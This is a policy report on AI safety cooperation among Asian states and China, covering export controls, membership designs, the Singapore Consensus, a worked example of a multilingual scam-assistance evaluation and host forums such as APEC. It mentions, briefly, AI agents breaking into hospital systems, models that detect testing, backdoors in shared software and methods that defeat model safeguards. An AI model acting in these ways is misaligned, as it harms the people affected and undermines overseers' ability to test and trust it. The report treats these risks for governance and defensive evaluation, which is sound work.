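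Civilian companies suffered too. China shipped Japan no gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium in June, according to Chinese customs data. Manufacturers use these materials in products such as cars and semiconductors, and The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that the shortages were hurting Japanese industry.

On 9 November 2026 China kept its wider export controls on hold under a truce with Washington, but did not suspend its dual-use restrictions on Japan. Prime Minister Takaichi then went to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where she and Xi shook hands but held no talks. She said at the summit that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972, according to The Jakarta Post's *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026).

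China presented the January ban largely as a military measure, yet ordinary manufacturers ran short of materials. Japan would therefore have reason to doubt a promise that Chinese participants would use shared test results only for civilian safety. Japan also links AI safety with economic security in its diplomacy. According to the Daily Tribune, Takaichi highlighted the new AI partnership with ASEAN and promised to address "arbitrary export restrictions" in the same speech.

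China claims most of the South China Sea, and its claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the sea's resources, but Beijing rejects the ruling. ASEAN and China have spent many years negotiating a code of conduct. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles* reports that they did not finish it while the Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and still had to agree on definitions of terms. Given these disputes, a Philippine official would be reluctant to describe a weakness in a port's control software at a meeting with Chinese counterparts.

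Supporters of inclusion point out that rivals still work together when they need each other. Jiji Press' *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026) reports that the two countries still have strong ties in advanced technology and that both are looking for new opportunities while cutting risks. In October a Chinese broker concluded that China's chip industry was still far from ending its dependence on Japan. Vietnam joined WAICO despite its maritime dispute with Beijing.

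A permanent ban on China could easily outlast the disputes that led to it, because relations can change faster than an organisation's membership rules. The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026) notes that President Marcos called for a reset with Beijing earlier in 2026. The front-runner to succeed him in 2028, Sara Duterte, is the daughter of a president who moved the country closer to China.

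These examples show that China's neighbours can cooperate with it during a dispute, but not that officials would be frank. Companies continue to trade because stopping would cost them money, whereas a ministry can keep an incident report to itself without anyone noticing. Reports about government networks should therefore stay among governments that trust one another. Warnings about new scams reveal much less and could go to everyone.

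### What the United States asks of its partners

American developers and agencies might withhold models and data from a body that includes China. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results more widely. The US government can also stop companies from sharing, as it showed in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models.

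Washington's firmest conditions concern chips. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that, under a rule announced on 16 November, companies now also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, because Washington sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that they will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments.

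American officials will review each application separately. They will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with the US agency enforcing the rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Data centres worldwide will also need a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that Washington may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

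Singapore and Malaysia, the two governments with the most at stake, chose to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there. Malaysia's trade minister said data-centre operators should comply, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

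The United States asks for political support on supply chains through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the signatories "aligned partners". They agree to protect sensitive technologies, including "knowledge", from "hostile actors", and plan working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI.

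The Pax Silica declaration names no country, and the State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that many see the declaration as building a bloc without China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

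The United States has thus made access to chips depend on distance from Chinese customers, but it has not openly set a similar condition for AI safety work. The declaration does not mention joint tests with Chinese institutes. The chip rule's threshold for computing power, equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, is also far too high to affect most tests. A few processors would be enough to repeat the multilingual test on a model of similar size.

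Washington could still apply pressure indirectly. An adviser quoted by CNA expects the rule to affect research institutes that want to own their chips. Malaysia's new safety institute might therefore need an American licence for its testing hardware, and its officials could worry that close work with Beijing would count against the application. Such work isn't among the published criteria, but American officials review applications case by case and have plenty of discretion.

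The best reply is that Washington itself deals with China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Washington has also opened its own AI dialogue with Beijing, so it cannot easily object to a workshop on scams in Kuala Lumpur. But great powers often allow themselves exceptions they deny to smaller partners, and the November rule shows how quickly American policy can tighten.

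Even without China, a regional body would also be unlikely to receive unreleased American models. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole international network such access, because the information was too sensitive even for some of its core members. Developers will probably continue to deal with one institute at a time. Japan or Singapore could protect these arrangements by keeping anything they receive from a developer out of the regional body, whether or not China is a member.

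### Taiwan's place

Beijing opposes Taiwan's participation in intergovernmental organisations. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but has not been invited since a government that Beijing distrusts took office in Taipei. If China joined a regional AI body, Taiwan's evaluation centre would probably lose any chance of a formal role. Other members might also stop inviting Taiwanese experts to workshops. Limiting China's role would not necessarily prevent this, because even a participant without a vote can threaten to leave.

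But leaving China out would not give Taiwan a seat. China is not a member of the international network, and neither is Taiwan. Some organisations include both because they do not require members to be states. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, admits customs territories, and Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China.

Even in Pax Silica, which does not include China, Taiwan is only a "participating non-signatory". Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that Taiwan endorsed the initiative through a joint statement with the unofficial American office in Taipei. Leaving China out would therefore probably bring Taiwan little more than informal access. That access is valuable in a field that depends on technical workshops, so it is a stronger argument for exclusion than most others. A compromise would be to let experts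 attend as individuals and not let participants object to each other's guests, though Beijing might refuse to join on those terms.

### Arrangements short of full membership

Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership for the international network. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared resources. Associate members would join working groups and see some resources, but would not vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects. The paper discusses making China an associate member or admitting selected Chinese institutions and individuals as observers.

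Associate status for China would give the other members an official counterpart, which they need if they want Beijing to act on a warning. Britain did something similar at Bletchley in 2023, when it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. The Chinese government might see this lesser status as an insult, especially now that it has founded its own organisation. It would be more likely to accept if several other countries had the same status.

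The second option is to invite particular institutions or people. IAPS suggests Tsinghua University's governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and individuals such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so inviting it would be close to inviting the government. Universities are easier to accept politically, but not much safer to trust with secrets. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so partners should give a Tsinghua researcher only what they would let the Chinese government see.

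Partners could also open some topics to China and close others. Adan and colleagues recommend trying out new participants in project groups that have a narrow task and a fixed end date. If a project on scam messages went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and the partners could use what they learned to plan the next one. Somebody would have to decide which topics are safe, and a project can become more sensitive as it goes on. For example, researchers studying scam messages might find a new way to defeat a model's safeguards.

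A more cautious choice would be to limit contact to unofficial or semi-official dialogue, which already takes place at events such as CnAISDA's July 2026 workshop in Shanghai. But the participants cannot order a company to repair a model, and a yearly meeting cannot help while an AI agent is breaking into hospital computer systems.

The last design is to admit China once it has met published conditions. These could include naming a testing body with access to models before release, publishing the results of agreed tests and appointing a contact who answers incident reports within a day. The same conditions should apply to every government, though few in the region could meet the first one today. China has accepted demanding terms before, to join the WTO, but the process took 15 years, from its 1986 application to join the WTO's predecessor to its membership in December 2001.

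| Design | What it gains | What it gives up | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate or observer status for the state | An official channel to Beijing | Some frankness in shared meetings, and probably a formal role for Taiwan | Existing members, or Beijing if it rejects a lesser seat |
| Named institutions or individuals | Technical expertise at a lower political cost | Authority over Chinese developers | The host government through visas, or Beijing through travel permission |
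| Access by topic | Joint work where interests overlap | Simplicity, since members must classify each project | Members of each project group, or a developer that withholds its model |
| Unofficial dialogue only | Early contact and room for candid discussion | Binding commitments and fast warnings | Almost nobody, though governments can keep their experts at home |
| Entry after set conditions | An incentive for China to open its testing | Possibly years of official cooperation | Any member that disputes whether China has met the conditions, or Beijing |

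The most practical starting point is to give China access topic by topic and use unofficial dialogue to prepare new projects. This deals with the security risks directly and does not require a decision on China's final status. China could gain associate status if the first projects went well.

Existing memberships will also limit the choice. The United States would probably resist full Chinese membership in the international network. In ASEAN AI Safe, China is already a dialogue partner that can contribute but has no seat on the planned council. All eleven ASEAN governments would have to agree to bar it completely, and seven of them have signed up to China's own organisation.

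## What safety work rival states can share

Giving China access topic by topic works only if its partners can tell which topics are safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge this. Its main example is the United States and China, whose researchers work together on AI more often than those of any other two countries. The two governments have cooperated much less, though in November 2024 they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

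### Four risks and four areas of work

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work in a given area could:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- help a rival more than it helps the other partners
- reveal secrets outside AI, such as how a country protects its digital infrastructure
- give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They apply these questions to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation, and judge the first two easier for rivals than the last two.

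Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The inspector confirms what the company has already declared, so in principle learns little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. They mostly record what all sides already know, so sharing them reveals little.

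Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A partner could tamper with a computing cluster bought for safety research, and the cluster could also be used to train a dangerous model. Evaluation is sensitive mainly because partners may have to share elicitation methods, which are ways to draw out a model's abilities. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, so a good elicitation method can also make a better product. A reliable test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

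These are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by how risky cooperation would be and do not investigate the benefits, so the ranking does not show where cooperation would do the most good. They also say rivals need not avoid the two harder areas.

### Where the ranking is weakest

Each of the four areas includes some work that is safe to share with a rival and some that is dangerous to share. For example, an evaluation of whether a model gives biased answers in Thai reveals almost nothing sensitive, while a data-centre inspection, which is a form of verification, could show a rival the centre's hardware and security systems. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both points, and single out multilingual testing as work that benefits from global cooperation. Governments would therefore do better to apply the four questions to each project than to rely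 on the ranking of whole areas.

Verification is also a long way from practical use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that researchers still have to solve technical problems before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems meet agreed conditions. Rival states may be able to research those problems together safely, but the work will not help a ministry in Jakarta soon.

Once the methods exist, using them may require a lot of trust. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In a study of this and similar cases, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Jeffrey Ding found that more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree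 of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Checks built into AI chips would probably be closer to the complex cases.

Protocols are politically vulnerable because states and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they cite Chinese actors who pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. A small regional body with few specialists would find such misuse harder to resist than a large one.

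The four risks also matter differently in Southeast Asia. Malaysia has no frontier developer whose lead China could erode, so it has little reason to worry about helping a rival catch up. It has much more reason to worry about revealing weak points in its ports or government networks. For most ASEAN states, the content of a shared file matters more than whether the project counts as verification or evaluation.

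Evaluation methods may also have become easier to share. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding by AI Frontiers that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are becoming more like American and British ones. If both sides use similar methods, comparing them reveals less. But the same paper notes that Chinese laboratories have not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities, so the similarity may not extend far beyond the Shanghai laboratory.

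Later proposals differ on where to start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with research on verification, followed by bilateral pilots and then a wider agreement. This order makes sense for a treaty that limits AI development, since no state would accept limits without a way to check on the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends early exchanges on test methods and joint evaluations, with agents, cyberattacks, fraud and biosecurity among the first subjects. This approach suits Southeast Asia better, because its governments need to know what existing models can do and are not negotiating limits on new ones.

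### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries have also tried to agree on what research the world needs. On 26 April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who produced the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). The eight-member planning committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University.

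Other contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from the Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean and British safety institutes. They took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers or governments.

The committee based the first draft on the International AI Safety Report and lists of research priorities from companies, institutes and academics. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text several times to keep the points of broad agreement. The final text covers three areas of research: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

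The organisers left out policy research, which probably made agreement easier. American and Chinese scientists can both want better tests for deception by AI without agreeing about export controls.

The document is best known for its claim that some safety advances give companies and countries little competitive edge but benefit everyone. It compares them to the work of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. For AI, it gives the examples of certain verification methods, risk management standards, and some evaluations.

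A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the updated version appeared in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The committee had grown to 14 members, five of them from Chinese organisations, up from two in 2025. Contributors also included staff from CAICT and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, three companies that build AI models and could act on the findings. But neither list of contributors identifies an official from any ASEAN government except Singapore's.

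The 2026 version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area includes incident response and faster repair of software weaknesses. The update also gives more attention to open-weight models, which it puts 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and to models that can recognise when somebody is testing them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The report compares rules on these points from China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union.

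The list of safety work that rivals could share has also grown. In 2025 the scientists described checks built into chips mainly as a way for computing providers to see what customers run. In 2026 they added that states could use these checks to verify agreements across borders without exposing company secrets. They also proposed sharing filters that remove material such as biological weapons instructions from training data, since no developer benefits from including it.

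The 2026 version gives less prominence to a warning in the 2025 version that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The matching passage drops the warning and calls better tests of dangerous capabilities an area of "shared global interest", though the executive summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Regional partners should keep the original warning, because the models have become more capable since 2025.

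Some safety work plausibly gives developers no competitive edge, but other work does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful, so a company that does this well gains an advantage. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because an AI developer can keep quiet about a breach for weeks, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot hide a crash.

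The Consensus also does not independently confirm the work of Bucknall and colleagues, because both versions cite their paper in support of the claim, and Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write all three documents. The 2026 version also cites *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which three people who worked on the update helped write. The agreement is still useful evidence that American and Chinese scientists want to study many of the same problems. It does not show that their governments would let them exchange the results, and the contributors did not all agree on which problems should come first.

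### An example: testing whether a model helps scammers

Singapore's institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and official teams from Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia could together test whether an open-weight model helps criminals run scams in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They would not need the developer's permission. Each team could run the model on its own computers with Singapore's free testing software, so none would have to give a rival access to its systems. This would avoid much of the danger that Bucknall and colleagues associate with joint testing.

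The teams would first check how often the model refuses to help, and then whether its help makes any difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. A model that translates a scam message into Vietnamese adds little if free translation software does it equally well. The teams could ask some volunteers to write a convincing message with the model and others to write one with a search engine and translation software. Fraud specialists would rate the messages without knowing which tools the writers had used.

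Such a comparison would be valuable because good ones are rare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises existing studies of this kind, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and methods that do not allow comparison.

The teams should also test the model twice, once as published and once with its safeguards removed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends separating a model's underlying harmful capability from the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The underlying capability matters most for an open-weight model, because criminals can remove the safeguards.

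National teams could share most of their test prompts with every member, because the prompts would describe common frauds that criminals already know, such as a caller pretending to be a police officer. A team that wrote 200 prompts could share 150 and keep 50 to run itself. If a later model did much better on the shared prompts than on the private ones, it may have been trained on the shared ones.

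**Scores** could also go to every member and, after a few weeks, to the public. Criminals might use a low score in Indonesian to choose a model, so the developer should have a chance to respond first. The delay would help less for a downloadable model than for a commercial chatbot, because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. Banks and telephone companies should therefore receive a general warning immediately.

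The model's full answers need more protection because some could be used as scam scripts. Only the reviewers and a second team that checks their marking need to read them. Other members could see short extracts that show why an answer failed.

Methods that defeat safeguards should go only to the teams that have to reproduce the result, because a method that works on one model may work on others. Every member could still learn that such a method exists and roughly how much effort it took.

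This rule causes a problem if the developer is Chinese. Alibaba, for example, cannot fix a fault in its next model without knowing how the testers found it, and under China's intelligence law the state could ask for whatever the company learns. Before telling the company, the testers should check whether the method also defeats other developers' models. If it does, they could describe only the type of fault and let Alibaba look for it.

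**Victim data** should stay in the country that holds it. Names, bank details and private messages do not help to test a model, and even an anonymised conversation could identify a victim or harm a police investigation. Thai investigators could instead describe a typical scam to the Thai team, which would use the description to write new prompts.

Most of this evaluation could therefore include China, even though Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation among the harder areas. The political objections to Chinese participation would remain, but only a few files would pose a security risk.

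### Why incident reports are different

An incident report is riskier to share than a scam test, which uses invented messages and a public model. The report concerns a real victim and may name a vulnerable system that its owner has not yet fixed, so a rival that read it could break in the same way. Incident reports are also more urgent, because a warning about an attack loses much of its value within hours.

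Bucknall and colleagues classify incident standards as protocols, which places them among the easier areas for cooperation. This is right for a shared reporting form, but some of the information entered on it would be harder to share. Governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, which details to report and who should receive them without revealing any secrets. They also need reports of incidents that never reach the press, since existing public databases rely on news articles.

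The solution is to split each report in two. Every member, including China, could receive a short warning that names the model and explains what it did, when it did it and what others should look for. In the Medicare case, the warning could have described the agent's behaviour in a sentence or two. A technical description of the weakness would go only to the system's owner, the software supplier and governments that the victim trusts. More members could see the technical description once the owner had fixed the weakness.

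Even short warnings depend on someone choosing to send them. The Singapore Consensus argues that a company or country may benefit from telling others about a model that criminals could misuse worldwide, because others can then reduce the risk. But only the sender faces embarrassment, even though everyone benefits, so national laws that require companies to report would bring in more warnings than a regional form by itself.

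### Tests for biological and cyber danger

Little of what was shared openly in the scam test could be shared safely in tests of biological and chemical risks. The prompts alone could show an attacker which steps matter, and a full set of correct answers would help even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and researchers publish the results of such tests in varying detail and withhold some because they are too sensitive. Thorough studies are also rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers can do. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have the skills or also lets novices attempt an attack.

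If a model finds a weakness in widely used software during a test, testers should quickly give the supplier the details needed to repair it. Users benefit once they install the repair. A biological weapon has no equivalent repair, so there is much less reason to spread the details of a successful biological test.

Rivals could still share some general information, including the level of danger at which a developer should hold back a model. They could also report that a named model had crossed that level without revealing the test questions. Such a report would be hard to check, and a government might suspect a rival of trying to damage a competitor's product.

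Secure testing systems may eventually let rival states test each other's AI models. In the design the Singapore Consensus describes, the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the test questions. Japan could then test an unreleased Chinese model without either side revealing its secrets. The Singapore Consensus says such systems are possible, but somebody still has to build them and decide how much access each test requires.

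For chemical and biological work, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests using specialised international bodies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to develop common tests and ways of assessing threats. China, Japan, South Korea and all the ASEAN states belong to the OPCW, so a regional AI body could leave the most sensitive chemical questions to it. Taiwan is not a member and would need another channel.

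### Tasks and memberships

In the table, "all" means the ASEAN states, Japan, South Korea and China. "Institutes only" means the safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and others once they can run such tests and protect the material.

| Task | All | All except China | Institutes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms and an incident form | Yes | Yes, but Chinese developers may not use them | Too narrow, since every government needs the form |
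| Scam prompts and scores in regional languages | Yes, with some prompts held back | Yes, but Chinese developers are less likely to fix faults | Yes, but they would need outside native speakers |
| Full scam answers and methods that defeat safeguards | No | No, since most members do not need them | Yes, for the teams that check the result |
| Victims' personal data | No | No | No |
| Short warnings about incidents | Yes | Yes, but Chinese developers may hear too late | Too narrow, since victims could be anywhere |
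| Details of unrepaired government systems | No | Only governments the victim trusts | Only if the victim asks for their help |
| Research on verification methods | Yes, with open code and no secret hardware | Yes, but Beijing may not trust the result | Yes, for early prototypes |
| A shared computing cluster | No, because of misuse and tampering | Possible, with strict access controls | Yes, the easiest to supervise |
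| Danger levels and general warnings about biological and cyber risks | Yes | Yes, but without commitments from Chinese developers | Yes, but other governments also need the warnings |
| Biological and cyber test questions and elicitation methods | No | No | Case by case, between institutes that trust each other |

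## Which existing regional body could host a wider initiative

Once governments know what they can share, they need an organisation to run the work. ASEAN AI Safe gives outside states no vote, and Taiwan cannot formally take part. A new body could have any membership its founders wanted, but creating one is slow. Even with China's strong backing, WAICO took a year to go from proposal to founding agreement. This section therefore considers whether an older regional body could do the job.

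A host needs suitable members, rules that allow work to begin, and permanent staff who can check an incident report on the day it arrives, which is not possible with only an annual summit.

| Body | Members | Decisions | Staff | AI record | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Plus Three | ASEAN, China, Japan, South Korea | Consensus | A unit in ASEAN's secretariat in Jakarta | Slight | Yes | No | No |
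| Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat | China, Japan, South Korea | All three must agree | A small office in Seoul | Talks, but no testing programme | Yes | No | No |
| East Asia Summit | ASEAN and eight partners | Consensus | A unit in ASEAN's secretariat | Slight, though leaders have discussed digital security | Yes | No | Yes |
| ASEAN defence ministers' meeting with partners | The same states as the East Asia Summit | Consensus | None of its own | A 2025 statement by the ASEAN ministers alone | Yes | No | Yes |
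| APEC | 21 economies, seven of them in ASEAN | Consensus, non-binding | A secretariat in Singapore | An AI initiative for 2026–2030 | Yes | Yes, as Chinese Taipei | Yes |

### Forums that include China but not Taiwan

ASEAN Plus Three has the best membership for an anti-scam programme that includes China. Its members include Cambodia and Myanmar, where many scam centres operate, and China, Japan and South Korea, which have the most technical expertise. It has also run practical projects, including an emergency rice reserve and a fund for currency crises.

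AI has been marginal to its work so far. Jiji Press reported that the leaders planned a joint statement on energy, food security and maritime trade for their summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. Prime Minister Takaichi told the meeting that there was "great potential" for cooperation against organised crime, and such cooperation would include work on AI-assisted fraud. But China's premier had already left Manila. Leaders' meetings are therefore a poor place to start anything new while the dispute lasts, and ministers and officials would have to do it instead.

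The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat has served China, Japan and South Korea since 2011. Each government pays a third of the budget, and the secretary-general's post rotates among them every two years. The secretariat would be a natural place for their AI evaluators to meet, but it depends on three governments that often quarrel. Their leaders met in May 2024 for the first time since 2019, and in November 2025 China postponed a meeting of the three culture ministers after Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. A similar dispute could disrupt a shared AI testing programme.

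The East Asia Summit includes the United States and China, but also Russia and India, and it exists mainly for leaders to talk. In October 2024 Russia and China blocked a proposed statement, mainly because of its wording on the South China Sea, according to an American official. The leaders could endorse a project that others had designed, but the summit has no staff to run one.

The defence ministers' meeting with partners is more practical than the summit. Its working groups cover subjects such as cybersecurity and disaster relief, and an ASEAN state and an outside partner jointly lead each group. In February 2025 the ASEAN ministers issued a joint statement on AI in the defence sector, agreeing to promote responsible use and exchange experience. The statement does not commit the eight partners, who disagree among themselves. For example, China did not endorse the document on military AI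 that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024.

South Korea's and Vietnam's AI laws exempt defence, so a defence forum could cover military AI, which civilian ministries cannot. It could, for instance, work out how one navy should warn another that an autonomous vessel has malfunctioned. It would be the wrong host for civilian safety work, because a hospital would hesitate to report a breach to a body run by soldiers, and most of the region's AI specialists work for ministries other than defence.

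### APEC's AI Initiative and China's year as chair

APEC is the only one of the five bodies in which China, Taiwan and the United States all sit. Taiwan joined in 1991 along with China and Hong Kong, because APEC admits economies, which need not be states. Taiwan's participation is restricted, and its president sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting instead of attending. But Taiwanese officials take part in the drafting, even when China is the host. The main gap in APEC's membership is in Southeast Asia, where Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste are not members.

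APEC's leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026–2030 at Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. It opens by presenting AI as a source of innovation, productivity, prosperity and resilience (APEC, 2025). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called it "the first joint vision for AI in APEC history", according to Kim's *APEC Leaders Pledge Cooperation on AI*. Lee emphasised growth, investment in infrastructure and cooperation among companies, governments and universities. Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads APEC's secretariat, later described the initiative as a practical framework for sharing expertise and building capability, in remarks that APEC published. The initiative therefore gives APEC a much weaker mandate for testing than for training.

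China took the APEC chair for 2026 with wider aims. Vice-Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for closer work on frontier technologies, standards that work across borders and a fair distribution of the benefits, according to Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen*. On 24 July China hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu. Its closing statement named four areas for cooperation, with secure development first, according to an APEC release (2026). That statement, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), is cautious, with members encouraging one another to share experience while "bearing in mind the diverse needs" of each economy.

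China sought a full "declaration" from the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, with practical results on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). It also asked members to back a separate AI statement. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reports that the proposed text combined safe and trusted development with wider use of AI in health care, education and energy.

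Two days before the summit ended, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had discussed the safe deployment of AI and reached an "important consensus", according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. But Taiwan's delegation said that many economies still disagreed about the text, including the terms "AI" and "SI", as udn's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports. SI is short for superintelligence, the term that President Trump prefers. The delegation added that the dispute was not simply between the United States and China, and that APEC often negotiates until the last minute.

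### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

APEC leaders adopted a "Shenzhen Outlook" on 19 November. The innovation section of the English text (APEC, 2026) refers almost throughout to "digital and emerging technologies", and AI appears there only in the title of the 2025 initiative. The leaders commend APEC's efforts "to advance discussions" on these technologies and promise to support "responsible approaches" and wider adoption. They assign no work on testing models or reporting AI incidents.

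In the sentence most useful for safety work, the leaders encourage economies to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies. The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), refers here to the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", which is consistent with the Taiwanese account of a dispute over wording. A member could cite either version to propose a project on AI-assisted fraud.

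The leaders also adopted a statement on emerging technologies and employment. It may be what remained of China's AI proposal, since it covers some of the same fields, including education, energy and health care. Most of it concerns jobs, skills and small firms, and the only safety it mentions is workplace safety. In the Chinese text, APEC (2026) assigns implementation to the working group on human resources, which will report on progress each year.

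China therefore got its themes of adoption and shared benefits into the texts, but very little on safeguards. ABC Color notes that observers had expected AI regulation to be one of China's main causes as chair. American opposition is a likely reason. Trump told the leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, so the United States might still accept a narrow project that involves no regulation.

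The title "Outlook" is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. A source told Reuters that the host had chosen it, and udn points out that China's state news agency still calls the text a leaders' declaration. Business representatives used plainer language about AI than the leaders did. In their own summit document, they asked that AI remain "controllable and reliable", according to TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses*.

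APEC will have some money for follow-up. President Xi pledged $20 million for practical cooperation and promised new bodies for digital technology and cross-border data, according to 韓's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 領導人就亞太共同體建設提出「深圳展望」* (2026). Vietnam takes over as chair in 2027, followed by Mexico, Singapore and Japan, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026). Vietnam has its own list of high-risk AI systems and could invite the others to compare theirs with it.

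APEC's work on privacy shows that a voluntary forum can produce a useful system without every member taking part. In 2011 its members created the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which approved auditors certify that a company protects personal data to a common standard. Economies could choose whether to join, and fewer than half did. APEC's reliance on consensus did not stop this smaller group from building the system with Taiwan as a full participant. But China never joined, and in 2022 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Canada and the Philippines set up a separate forum to extend the system beyond APEC. An AI project that started in the same way could easily end up without China too.

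### Evidence from 327 policy documents

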